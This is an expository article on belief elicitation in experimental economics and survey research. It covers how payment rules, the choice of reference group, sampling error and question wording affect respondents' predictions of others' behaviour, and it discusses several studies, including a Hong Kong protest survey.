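# Paying people to predict another group's behaviour, and whether payment makes the predictions more accurate

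## What a paid prediction task measures

A paid prediction task measures what people believe about how other people behave. A researcher asks participants to estimate what members of a group did or will do, compares each estimate with what the group actually did, and pays the participants whose estimates come close. Experimental economists developed much of the technique under the name "belief elicitation", and survey researchers now use it to study social norms, politics and economic expectations.

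Suppose a researcher gives 100 people a $10 bonus each and lets each person decide privately whether to give part of it to a charity. Forty of them do. The researcher then asks other people, who know how the choice worked but not the results, how many of the 100 gave something. Anyone whose answer falls between 35 and 45 earns $5.

The people who answer are the *respondents*, and the 100 whose choices they estimate are the *reference group*. The *realised value* is the number of people the researcher recorded as giving, which here is 40. A *payment rule* is the formula that turns an estimate and a realised value into money or a chance of money. The rule here pays $5 for an estimate inside the band and nothing for one outside it, but some rules are far more elaborate. An *unpaid estimate*, which economists often call "introspection", is one for which the researcher offers no reward for accuracy.

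Respondents described as "unpaid" often still get something, such as a *flat fee*, which is a fixed payment for answering that does not depend on accuracy. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) class an answer as introspection whether or not the respondent gets a flat fee. Some experiments on payment compare accuracy pay with a flat fee of about the same size. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) gave one group of online participants $0.20 for each belief they reported, regardless of accuracy, while two other groups averaged $0.24 and $0.27 under rules that rewarded accuracy. Because the groups were paid similar amounts, a difference between the flat-fee group's answers and the others' mostly reflects whether pay depended on accuracy.

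Tasks in the field look much like the charity example, but the prize in the instructions can be much larger than the amount a respondent can expect to receive. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), 1,200 survey respondents predicted average daily step counts and participation rates, among other outcomes. A prediction within 5 percent of the truth qualified for reward points worth 500 yen, but if many people qualified, a lottery would pick at most 24 winners. If 600 respondents had qualified, each would have had a 4 percent chance of the reward, worth 20 yen on average.

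### What others do and what others think

A prediction task can ask about conduct (how many of the 100 gave) or opinion (how many of the 100 think people ought to give), and the right answers can differ widely. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that 62 percent of US adults try to fight global warming, while 79 percent think that people in the US should. They rewarded respondents for accurate estimates of both shares, but 67 percent underestimated the first and 76 percent underestimated the second, for which the average guess was 61 percent.

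That 61 is almost exactly the true share for behaviour. Confusing the two questions can therefore matter a lot, because a respondent who answered about what people do when asked what people think would have looked badly misinformed while being nearly right about behaviour. Such misreading probably does not explain the result, since most respondents also guessed low when asked about behaviour.

The realised value also differs in kind. Researchers can count donations, but they can learn opinions only from what people say, so a respondent who predicts opinions is predicting survey answers, including those given out of politeness. Reports of behaviour can have the same weakness, and the 62 percent figure is self-reported. For that reason, Andre and colleagues also had people divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, carried out a random subset of those choices, and studied respondents'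 beliefs about the donations. They found the same underestimation.

The label "second-order belief" does not distinguish these questions, so it is safer to check the wording that respondents saw. Burdea and Woon use the label for beliefs about how well other people would do on a quiz. In *Experimental methods*, a later survey of the field, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) use it for beliefs about what another player believes. In the charity example, this second usage would cover a further question, which is how many givers the members of the reference group themselves expected.

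### How money could change an answer

Paying for accuracy might make people more honest. Suppose a respondent faced the same choice last week and kept the whole $10. If she now says that hardly anyone gave, she looks ordinary instead of mean, and without a reward for accuracy she has nothing to lose by saying it. With a $5 prize, a false excuse could lose her the money. Schlag and colleagues think people may distort their predictions in this way in virtually every experiment where they trade their own earnings against someone else's, although they had found no direct evidence of it when they wrote. The prize also has to be large enough, because a respondent who cares more about having been in the right than about the money will give the same answer with or without it, as Charness and colleagues point out.

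Payment can also affect predictions by getting people to think more. A tired respondent at the end of a long session may type "50" because it is quick. A prize gives her a reason to picture the 100 people, remember the last collection at work, and arrive at a number. Burdea and Woon found that the flat fee produced the most answers of exactly 50 percent, both when participants judged facts and when they judged other people's knowledge. They suggest that the quality of online answers may depend less on whether a rule prevents dishonesty than on whether people understand the task and make the effort to "construct" a belief. An older experiment by Theo Offerman and colleagues provides similar evidence. Schlag and colleagues report that half of its subjects said they would have given different answers without the payment, often easier ones. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison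 group.

Wilson (2024), in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, gives two reasons for paying respondents: forming a clear belief takes effort, and ego or party loyalty can influence their answers. If effort is the obstacle, he adds, the payment has to rise noticeably as predictions get closer. Respondents who can't see how much more they would earn by thinking longer have little reason to do so.

A respondent can also give a more accurate answer by looking it up. The best evidence on this comes from Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, who ran experiments in a representative online survey of more than 3,600 people in Germany. They offered a random part of the sample an extra reward, worth about half of what people earned for the whole survey, for a roughly correct answer. The offer made people spend longer on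 a question about average earnings with and without a university degree, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. It did improve accuracy on a question about yearly public spending per school student (about 7,400 euros).

The difference seems to depend on whether a search engine can find the answer. The German statistical office publishes the spending figure regularly, while the researchers had calculated the earnings figures themselves. Paid respondents' answers about spending clustered around the numbers at the top of the search results. Grewenig and colleagues then took a fresh sample of more than 4,000 people, offered no reward for accuracy, and encouraged some of them to use a search engine. This raised accuracy about as much as payment had. In a further test, telling respondents that a correct answer mattered to the researchers had no effect. The evidence that paid respondents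 looked up the answer is strong but circumstantial, because nobody watched them search.

In the charity example, a respondent at home with $5 at stake may well look online. The number 40 is not on any website, but national figures on giving are, and perhaps the results of similar experiments are too.

Payment can also do harm, usually when respondents misunderstand the payment rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, telling the truth is the best answer under this rule for nearly everyone. When the researchers gave participants transparent information about the incentives, error rates passed 40 percent, and only 15 percent of participants reported the truth consistently. Truth-telling was highest when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. In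 the published version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) describe the errors as systematic, with answers shifted towards the centre of the scale.

This kind of shift in reported predictions is worse than random noise because researchers can mistake it for a real result. If respondents believe that 80 of the 100 people gave, but a confusing rule leads them to report 65, the researcher may conclude that people underestimate each other's generosity.

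### The belief already held, or the best forecast

Whether any of these changes counts as an improvement depends on whether the researcher wants the most accurate report of the truth or the belief the person actually holds. Charness and colleagues, who credit an anonymous reviewer with this distinction, note that the person's actual belief matters more when it is supposed to explain choices they have already made.

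Economists often need to know what people believe in order to explain their choices. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, use the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer may offer half out of kindness, or out of fear that a lower offer will be rejected. The offer is the same in both cases, and only the proposer's belief about the other player distinguishes the two motives.

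The charity example works the same way if the respondent has also made the choice himself. Suppose he gave $3 last week, when he vaguely assumed that 90 of the 100 would give. Today a researcher offers him $5 for an accurate prediction, so he thinks it over and answers 45. That prediction is accurate enough to earn the $5, but it is wrong as an explanation of his gift, because he expected nearly everyone else to give when he made it. The researcher would have learned more about last week's choice if he had answered 90 without much thought.

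Accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure for researchers who want to know what people believe. Schlag and colleagues show that an error in a belief and an error in reporting it can offset each other. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 90 percent chance that a randomly drawn member of some group gave, when the true share is 70 percent. Under some payment rules, people who dislike risk have an incentive to shade their answers towards the middle, so she reports 75. Her answer is now closer to the truth but further from her belief. A researcher who ranks payment rules by accuracy would prefer the rule that distorted her report. Schlag and colleagues add that this objection doesn't apply if the purpose is accurate prediction.

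Paying for predictions can also change the choice that the stated belief is meant to explain. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which some players in a repeated game stated beliefs for pay, some stated them without pay, and some were never asked. Play was much the same with unpaid questions as with none, but paid questions changed it. Charness and colleagues note that this effect appeared only in early rounds and for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) formally requires that truthful reporting be the only way to maximise expected payment, and that adding the belief question leave the set of best actions unchanged. A simpler precaution is not to mention the belief question until the person has chosen. This protects the choice, but a paid respondent can still think afresh before answering.

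Paying for accuracy probably doesn't always distort the belief a person holds, because the answer given without such pay may not be that belief either. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) compared a flat fee with accuracy pay in a survey modelled on the one the New York Fed runs. The average forecast of inflation over the next year was 6.1 percent under the flat fee and 2.7 percent under accuracy pay. Respondents paid for accuracy rounded less and took longer, and in a second wave of the survey they reported only modestly more searching. Their forecasts were also more consistent with their spending plans, as one would expect if accuracy pay had revealed beliefs that people act on. Drobot and colleagues attribute the change mostly to more careful reporting. If so, the flat-fee average reflected inattention to the survey more than any settled view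 about prices.

This reading is plausible but uncertain. People may under-report their searching, and a respondent who has just thought hard about inflation may let her conclusion affect the spending plans she states next. Many respondents may also have had no belief about the matter until someone asked, as Burdea and Woon's word "construct" suggests. For those respondents, the researcher can measure only a belief formed in response to the question, whether quickly or carefully.

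Greater honesty helps with both aims, because a respondent who stops making excuses reports something closer to her own view and usually closer to the truth. Looking things up helps only the forecast. Grewenig and colleagues note that researchers usually want the beliefs people already held, not ones updated from outside sources, and they took their results as support for unpaid questions. A later abstract of *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* is milder and describes a trade-off between more effort and the risk of online search. More thought helps the forecast, but it helps recover the held belief only where the unpaid answer was careless. Healy (2026), in a set of course slides called *ExpEcon Methods*, lists better-formed beliefs among the arguments for paying and then asks, "But do we want that??" Experimental results differ on how often payment improves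 accuracy, but even a clear improvement would not answer his question.

What researchers want a paid prediction task to measure tends to depend on their field. Experimental economists who study games mostly want the belief people already hold, because they want to explain the moves people make. Researchers who study social norms and political misperception also want the held belief, because correcting a mistaken belief is worthwhile only if people hold it outside the survey. When Andre and colleagues told respondents the true shares, average donations to the climate charity rose by $12 for the figure on behaviour and by $16 for the figure on opinion. Forecasting researchers want the most accurate prediction they can get, so they wouldn't object if a weather forecaster checked the barometer first. The quadratic scoring rule, for decades the standard way to pay for stated probabilities, goes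 back to Glenn Brier's 1950 work on giving weather forecasters a reason to state honest chances of rain.

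## Choosing the group, the behaviour and the wording of the question

The researcher made several decisions in writing the charity question, which asks how many of these 100 people gave part of their bonus. She picked the people, used choices she had already recorded, observed those choices herself instead of asking people about them, and requested a count. Each decision affects how confidently she can conclude that a wrong answer reflects a wrong belief.

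### The group and the sample

A reference group can be a closed set, such as everyone else in the room, or a sample that stands for a larger population, such as 1,000 adults chosen to represent a country. A closed set is easier to describe, and the researcher can record what every member did. But beliefs about a room full of students may not apply to people in general.

Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, asked about a closed set of people in a laboratory experiment with 168 participants. Participants played a game in which one option paid €2 for certain and the other paid €3 only if their partner also chose it. Half of them then guessed how many of 20 randomly chosen people in the session had picked the risky option. The researchers left the respondent and her partner out of the 20. If they had included the respondent, she would have known one of the 20 choices, or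 5 percentage points of the answer. People who took the risk would then have had good reason to guess higher than people who didn't, and the gap would have looked like the consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to behave as you do.

How a sample is recruited matters as much as its size. If the 100 people in the charity example answered an advertisement for a study of generosity, they may well have given more than their neighbours would. A respondent who is asked about "people in this town" could then be right about the town and still lose the prize. Telling respondents how the researcher found the 100 people at least lets them predict the right group.

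### Luck in the sample

Even a random sample differs from its population by chance. Suppose that 40 percent of a large population would give, and a researcher draws 50 people. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample's share and the population's, is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 50, or about 7 points. The researcher offers a prize for any prediction within 2 points of the sample's share. A respondent who knows the population share exactly and predicts 40 percent wins only if 19, 20 or 21 of the 50 people gave, which happens about a third of the time.

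| People in the sample | Standard error (points) | Chance of winning with a prediction of 40% | Chance of winning with a prediction of 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 33% | 23% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 39% | 19% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 61% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 81% | under 1% |

The last column shows that a small sample also weakens the reward for knowing more. With 50 people and a $5 prize, the respondent who knows the truth can expect to earn only about 50 cents more than one who is 6 points off. With 1,000 people the difference is about $4.

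Recruiting more respondents doesn't correct for a small sample of the group they are predicting, because the researcher scores every respondent against that same sample. If 40 percent of the group gives, but 24 of the 50 people sampled do, a thousand respondents who all correctly answer 40 percent will seem to underestimate generosity by 8 points. The researcher could easily publish that as a widespread misperception.

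A researcher who wants to make claims about a population should therefore record many hundreds of choices, or count predictions within a wider band as correct. She should also tell respondents whether she will score them against the sample or the population. This tells them what they are predicting, and it stops her from presenting an error about 50 particular people as an error about a country. It doesn't remove the luck of the sample, because someone who knows only that the population share is 40 percent should answer 40 percent either way.

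### Past or future, observed or reported

If the researcher has already recorded the behaviour, she can pay respondents on the spot. If the behaviour hasn't happened yet, nobody can look up the answer, but she has to wait for the outcome before paying. Schlag and colleagues note that household surveys typically can't pay for accuracy because the researcher can't verify the answers immediately.

Predicting future behaviour creates two further problems. A flood the week after the survey might double donations, and the respondents' errors would then reflect news they couldn't have had. Standard payment rules also depend on the prediction having no effect on the outcome, but someone who has predicted that most of her office will join next week's collection can persuade colleagues to join. The charity example avoids both problems because the researcher recorded the choices before asking for predictions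 and kept the results to herself.

A researcher who can't observe the behaviour has to score predictions against self-reports. If 40 of 100 people gave but 55 say they did, a respondent who predicts what people will claim does better than one who correctly believes that 40 gave. *Measuring Norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2022) examines this problem in a method that Bicchieri and Xiao devised for studying social norms. Participants first say which action they consider most appropriate, with no reward for accuracy, and then earn money for correctly guessing what others said.

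The simplest remedy is to ask how many of the 100 *said* they gave. That makes the scoring fair, but the prediction then reflects beliefs about the group's honesty as well as its generosity.

### Counts, percentages, averages and distributions

For yes-or-no behaviour, the researcher can ask for a count, a percentage, or the chance that one randomly drawn person did it. When several people have faced the same choice, Schlag and colleagues recommend asking about the group, because respondents seem to find frequencies easier to understand. They cite Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, who found that people cannot in general convert between probabilities, percentages and frequencies. Two respondents with the same belief may therefore give different answers if asked in different formats.

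Half of Schlag and Tremewan's participants estimated how many of 20 people had picked the risky option, and the other half stated the chance that a randomly selected person had picked it. Of those who stated a chance, 27 percent answered exactly 50 percent, while only 5 percent of those who gave a count said 10 out of 20. Giving a count took 56 seconds on average, including reading the instructions, and stating a chance took 162 seconds. Among people who stated a chance, 45 percent of those who solved none of three short reasoning puzzles answered 50 percent, compared with 22 percent of the rest, so many of the 50 percent answers were probably due to confusion.

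The experiment doesn't isolate the wording, though, because the payment rule differed too. People who gave a count won €2 for an exact match. The others were paid by probability matching, in which the respondent in effect chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. This rule takes much longer to explain. The counts were also no more accurate. The average answer was about 25 points from the true share in the count group and 23 points in the other.

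Asking for a count loses some precision. Suppose a respondent thinks that each of *n* people independently gave with probability *p*, and she wins only if her guess is exactly right. Her best guess is the largest whole number that does not exceed (*n* + 1)*p*, because raising the guess from *b* − 1 to *b* improves her chances as long as *b* is below (*n* + 1)*p*. A guess of *b* therefore places *p* between *b*/(*n* + 1) and (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 19 people, that interval is 5 percentage points wide. The loss is small in practice, since 88 percent of the chances that Schlag and Tremewan's participants stated were multiples of 5.

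A larger group narrows the interval but makes an exact match rarer. If 40 percent of a population gives, a respondent who knows that rate will match the count 25 percent of the time with a group of 10 and 8 percent of the time with a group of 100. Charness and colleagues warn that people may care less about the task when the prize is so hard to win, but they also think groups of 10 or 100 can make the question particularly simple.

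The calculation no longer holds if the respondent thinks more than one value of *p* is possible. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that 20 of the 100 gave and a 40 percent chance that 70 did. If the prize is for an exact match, she should say 20, the more likely number. If she is asked for the chance that a randomly drawn person gave, she should say 40 percent, because 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40. If 40 people actually gave, the same belief produces an answer that is 20 too low in the first format and a correct answer in the second.

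For amounts of money, researchers usually ask about the average, and they have to specify whom it includes. If 40 people give $5 each and 60 give nothing, the average gift is $5 among givers and $2 among everyone. The average also doesn't show how the amounts are distributed. In a group of 100, it would be $4 if everyone gave $4, or if 40 people gave the full $10 and the rest gave nothing.

Asking respondents how many people gave nothing, $1 to $5, or $6 to $10 shows how they think the amounts were distributed, but it takes more effort. Schlag and colleagues report that when people judge each outcome separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 100 percent, possibly because naming an outcome makes it seem more likely. They favour on-screen sliders that keep the total at 100 and display every outcome equally prominently. The researcher should also make clear that she wants the split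 within the group. A respondent who enters equal shares may believe that the group divided evenly, or may have no idea how it divided.

### One partner, a random stranger or everyone

In many experiments, respondents predict the behaviour of people they have just played against. The researcher can ask about the respondent's own partner, about some other person in the session, or about everyone else. If the researcher paired people at random, respondents know nothing that distinguishes their partner from the others, so all three questions should get the same answer.

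Folli and Wolff (2022), in *Biases in Belief Reports*, found that people report different beliefs when asked about the whole population than when asked about their partner. They had noticed that the major economic studies reporting a consensus effect all asked about the whole population. Studies of whether people's choices fit their beliefs typically asked about the partner and found no such effect.

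To find out why, they had 145 participants play 24 rounds of a game with changing partners and no feedback. In each round, both players picked one of four boxes, and each won €7 if their picks differed. The sensible choice was therefore the box the partner was least likely to pick. After choosing, participants stated how likely their partner was to pick each box, and could win another €7 under a binarized scoring rule.

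| Whose choice the respondent predicted | Average probability placed on the respondent's own box | Respondent had picked the box she rated least likely | Respondent had picked the box she rated most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 23.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| A random other person | 20.5% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| Her own partner | 15.9% | 71.5% | 17.1% |

People look far more rational in the bottom row. A researcher who asked about partners would conclude that participants acted on their beliefs more than 70 percent of the time, while one who asked about everyone would conclude that they did so half the time.

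The question about a random other person (middle row) used the same format and payment formula as the question about the partner and changed only the identity of the person. Its results were close to those for the question about everyone else, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. So the effect seems to come from asking about someone whose choice affects the respondent's own earnings, not from the difference between a percentage and a probability.

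In Folli and Wolff's explanation, people who have picked a box tend to think that others picked it too. If the question is about their partner, that belief implies that they chose badly, so they adjust it until their choice looks sensible, which the researchers call ex-post rationalization. If the question is about other people, they can keep the belief and still see their choice as sensible, because their partner may have differed from the others.

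If this is right, asking for the belief before the choice should remove the adjustment, because respondents do not yet have a choice to justify. It did so in a further experiment with 86 people, where the average probability on the respondent's own box rose from 15.9 to 19.5 percent for partners and barely changed for random others.

*Biases in Beliefs* (Bauer and Wolff, 2018), an earlier version of the project, tied the consensus effect to questions about everybody else or an unspecified person. A later experiment with 222 people changed that view. Participants played a two-player game twice, switching roles and partners in between, and before the second round they predicted what people in their old role would do. They had no need to justify their earlier choice, because they had made it in a different role against someone else. Those who had chosen "left" placed 23.5 points more on others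 choosing "left", and asking about the partner instead of everyone changed this by less than a point. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that the consensus effect is present with every wording, and that rationalization hides it when people are asked about a partner and matching that partner would lower their payoff.

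The researchers also looked for wishful thinking. In a game with 70 participants, a computer sometimes replaced a person's choice at random, and the person then predicted their partner's choice. People did not shift their predictions towards whatever would have made the computer's choice win.

Folli and Wolff recommend asking respondents about a random other person or everyone else, rather than their partner. These answers are still biased towards the respondent's own choice, but the direction of the bias is known. Answers about a partner may contain two opposing biases, and nobody can tell whether they cancel out. Not asking about the partner also reduces hedging, where someone chooses a prediction to offset the risk in another paid decision. Asking respondents before they make their own choice would prevent both biases, but might change that choice.

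A respondent who took no part in the charity decision has no partner and nothing to justify, so the researcher can use whichever format is easiest to understand.

### Wording faults that look like false beliefs

Questions often use a vague label for the group. Suppose that 40 percent of students would give and 60 percent of adults in general would, and a researcher asks students about "people" but scores their answers against what students do. If half of the respondents picture their classmates and half picture the public, the average answer will be 50 percent, which is 10 points too high even though nobody's belief is wrong. If the answers form two clusters instead of one, respondents may have had different groups in mind. The researcher can ask them afterwards whom they pictured, or give a random half of them a more precise label and see whether their answers differ.

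An unclear time window biases answers in one direction, because the share of people who have given to charity can only grow as the period gets longer. If the researcher recorded gifts over a month and respondents think of a year, they will seem to overestimate generosity. Naming the month should remove this error, but it would not correct a belief that people are more generous than they are. The researcher can also use the same wording to ask respondents about their own giving. If they report more giving than the reference group's records show, they may have a longer period in mind, or they may be flattering themselves.

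When asked for an unfamiliar percentage, many respondents answer 50, which can badly distort the average if the true share is far from the middle. If the truth is 10 percent, and a quarter of respondents type "50" while the rest answer correctly, the average is 20 percent, twice the true figure. The median is still 10, so a large gap between average and median is a warning sign. Some respondents may also type a count instead of a percentage. In a group of 20, an answer of "12" could mean 12 percent or 12 people, which is 60 percent. A cluster of answers at or below the size of the group suggests this mistake. A reference group of exactly 100 makes it harmless, because the count and the percentage are then the same number.

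Paying for accuracy doesn't reliably fix such problems. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) found that reported beliefs depend on an uninformative default that the question's design suggests, even when payment is incentive-compatible, meaning that respondents do best by reporting what they believe. The paper found this in the lab, in sports betting and in official inflation expectations. The number of answer options could plausibly set such a default, since someone with no opinion might start from 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four.

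Rewording affects some tasks less. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* tested several versions of a task in which people rate how appropriate an action is and earn money for matching other people's ratings. The original instructions left it unclear whether participants should give their own view or their view of what others think, but clarifying this made no significant difference to the results. Participants who all misread that task in the same way can still earn the money because their ratings match, whereas they would miss out if a researcher scored their predictions against recorded behaviour.

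## Choosing the payment rule

A respondent can understand the question perfectly and still have several reasonable answers. She is rarely certain how many of the 100 people gave. She may think that 40 is likely, 30 or 50 less likely, and 80 just possible, but she can enter only one number. The payment rule determines which number earns her the most, and it isn't always the one the researcher meant to ask for.

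### One belief, several best answers

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only 10 people faced the charity choice, and that a respondent thinks the number who gave is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent respectively.

| Her answer | Chance of being exactly right | Chance of being within 1 | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
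| 3 | 25% | 75% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 0% | 45% | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 8.0 |

An *exact-match prize* pays only for the correct number, so her best answer is 2, the mode (most likely value) of her belief. A *near-match prize* also pays for answers within a stated distance of the correct number. If that distance is 1, her best answer is 3, because it gives her a 75 percent chance of winning, which happens if the number is 2, 3 or 4.

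The last two columns matter when pay falls gradually as answers get worse. Suppose the researcher pays $10, minus $1 for each person the answer is off by. If the respondent raises her answer from 2 to 3, she has a 70 percent chance of earning $1 more, because three or more people gave, and a 30 percent chance of earning $1 less. If she raises it from 3 to 4, she has only a 45 percent chance of earning $1 more and a 55 percent chance of earning $1 less. She should stop at 3, the median of her belief.

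If the deduction grows with the square of the error, her best answer is 3.5, the mean. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, prove the general versions of these results. The proof for the squared penalty is short. For any answer *r*, the average squared error equals the variance of the belief plus (*r* − mean)². The variance is 1.75 here, and nothing she writes on the form can change it. The second term is zero only when she reports the mean. (If the form takes only whole numbers, 3 and 4 are equally good.)

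For a near-match prize, they show that if the belief has a single peak, the best answer is no further from the mode than the prize's margin of error. In the example, it is exactly that far from the mode. If the respondent answered 2, the range of winning outcomes would include 1, which she considers impossible, so she does better with a higher answer whose range includes 4 instead.

The choice of rule can create what looks like a misperception. If 35 percent of people really give, the earlier respondent who expected either 20 or 70 givers seems to underestimate generosity by 15 percentage points under an exact-match prize, but looks perfectly accurate under a squared penalty. The gap often runs in a predictable direction, because a belief about uncommon behaviour can spread further upwards than downwards. Exact-match answers about rare acts will therefore tend to fall below respondents' means,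 and answers about very common acts above them. This problem disappears if a belief is symmetric around one peak, because its mode, median and mean are then the same.

Canen and Chakraborty add that an unpaid question doesn't determine which of these summaries to report. A perfectly rational respondent could give her mode, median, mean or something else. Paid and unpaid estimates could therefore differ because the payment rule changed which summary people reported, even if it made them no more careful or honest.

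Small changes to a near-match prize can matter too. With a group of 100 and a margin of 5, a respondent who is sure that nobody gave can expect to win with any answer from 0 to 5, so the researcher cannot infer an exact belief from the answer. A margin stated as a percentage of the truth, like the 5 percent in the Japanese step-count survey, favours higher guesses. A prediction of 8,000 steps wins if the truth falls within a range about 800 steps wide, compared with about 400 for a prediction of 4,000.

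Some researchers give the prize to whoever comes closest. Canen and Chakraborty describe a survey of Saudi husbands' views on women working outside the home, which offered $20 for the most accurate guess. Respondents in such a contest have some reason to consider what others will guess, and perhaps to avoid a number that many others will choose. Canen and Chakraborty argue that with about 1,500 participants the contest works much like an exact-match prize, since only a guess extremely close to the truth can win.

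### The Hong Kong protest survey

For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues surveyed students at a Hong Kong university on 24 June 2016, a week before the city's annual pro-democracy march. They asked the students whether they planned to take part, and to guess what percentage of the study's participants planned to. Students earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar, if their guess was within 2 percentage points of the true share.

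The true share was 17 percent. The 1,234 students who completed all three rounds of the study guessed about 16 percent on average, but few individual guesses were that close. About seven in ten students guessed too low, averaging about 8 percent, and the rest guessed too high, averaging about 36 percent.

The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true share. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one and became more likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues concluded that students treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own. Many theoretical models of protest had assumed the opposite, that people join when they expect others to.

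Canen and Chakraborty argue that the prize allows another interpretation. In the standard model of such a decision, a student weighs all the turnouts she thinks possible, so her decision depends on the mean of her belief about turnout. But the HK$10 prize rewarded her for reporting something close to the mode.

In their example, a student's belief about turnout has a mode of 14 percent and a mean of 27 percent, because she takes the possibility of a large turnout seriously. When she learns that the true share is 17 percent, her reported guess rises from 14 while her mean falls from 27. If she then stays at home, the researcher will wrongly conclude that she did so because she had come to expect more marchers. She had actually come to expect fewer, and the older models predict that this would make her stay at home.

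Canen and Chakraborty estimated how common this might be by fitting a flexible family of beliefs to the students' guesses, assuming each guess was a mode. In 34.8 percent of the simulated beliefs, the news would have moved the mean and the mode in opposite directions. They recommend a squared penalty for studies like this one because it elicits the mean, which the theory requires.

The 34.8 percent shows that a reversal could have happened on a meaningful scale, but it is weak evidence that one did, because it rests on an assumed shape for beliefs that nobody measured. Cantoni and colleagues had suggested that the mean and mode were probably close. Canen and Chakraborty reply that, with only one number per student, the data can't show how far apart the two were for any student. They also concede that students may not have reported modes at all, which seems a real possibility when the prize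 is worth about a dollar and working out the best answer takes some thought. The published version, *Belief elicitation in political protest experiments* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2023), sets out when the sign of an estimated effect reverses.

Other specialists would keep the near-match prize. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy advises researchers not to ask people for the mean of a number such as a test score. He writes that "the mean is not a real thing" but a calculated quantity, and that paying people to report it truthfully requires extra assumptions about them. He prefers a prize for an exact match, or for a near match if there are many possible values.

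For researchers who dislike the mode, he suggests eliciting the median with a list of choices. In each row, the respondent chooses between a 50 percent chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the number is less than *x*, where *x* rises from row to row. The researcher pays for one row. The respondent in the table above thinks there is a 30 percent chance that fewer than 3 people gave and a 55 percent chance that fewer than 4 did. She chooses the 50 percent chance when *x* is 3 and the bet when *x* is 4, so her median is 3.

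The disagreement is partly about how the answer will be used. Paying for a near match does little harm if a researcher only wants to know whether people can guess turnout, but if she is testing a theory about expected turnout she needs the mean, because a mode may mislead her about the direction of an effect. She could instead ask for the chance that one randomly drawn student planned to march, which should equal the mean share. Healy recommends this format anyway because it is simpler, but he warns that Leo and Stelnicki found that people's beliefs about a single person and about a whole group don't fit together as the mathematics requires. A researcher who collects one kind of answer therefore can't safely convert it into the other.

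### The quadratic rule

Paying for a stated probability is harder than paying for a count, because a respondent may say 70 percent but the randomly drawn person either gave or didn't. The *quadratic scoring rule* codes the outcome as 1 if the person gave and 0 if not, then deducts the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability from the maximum payment. If the maximum payment is 1 and the respondent states a probability *r*, she receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the person gave and 1 − *r*² if the person didn't.

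Suppose she really believes the probability is *p*. Her average payment is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is zero when she reports *r* = *p*. Anyone who wants to maximise their expected payment therefore does best by reporting truthfully. This is the same squared penalty as in the earlier example, because the mean of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

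Under this formula, a wrong answer costs little. With a maximum payment of $10 and a true belief of 70 percent, the possible payments are as follows.

| Stated probability | Payment if the person gave | Payment if not | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.80 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

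Economists call a payoff flat when people lose little by reporting something other than what they believe. For example, a respondent who believes the answer is 70 but says 60 gives up 10 cents. If she says 50, she gives up 40 cents, or 4 percent of the maximum, and avoids having to think about the question.

Other rules that reward truthful reports have flat incentives too. Schlag and colleagues prove that any other truth-rewarding rule with the same minimum and maximum payments punishes errors less than the quadratic rule does near at least one belief. A researcher can make the incentives steeper for certain beliefs by changing the rule, but to make them steeper for every belief, she has to raise the prize.

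The table also shows why people who dislike risk move their answers towards 50 percent. Answering 50 guarantees $7.50. For someone who believes the chance is 70 percent, answering 70 pays either $9.10 or $5.10, which averages 40 cents more. Many people would give up part of that 40 cents to narrow the gap between the two payments, which they can do by answering closer to 50.

The size of the distortion depends on the person. For a respondent who dislikes risk, the best answer satisfies

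*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (value of an extra dollar if the person gave) / (value of an extra dollar if not).

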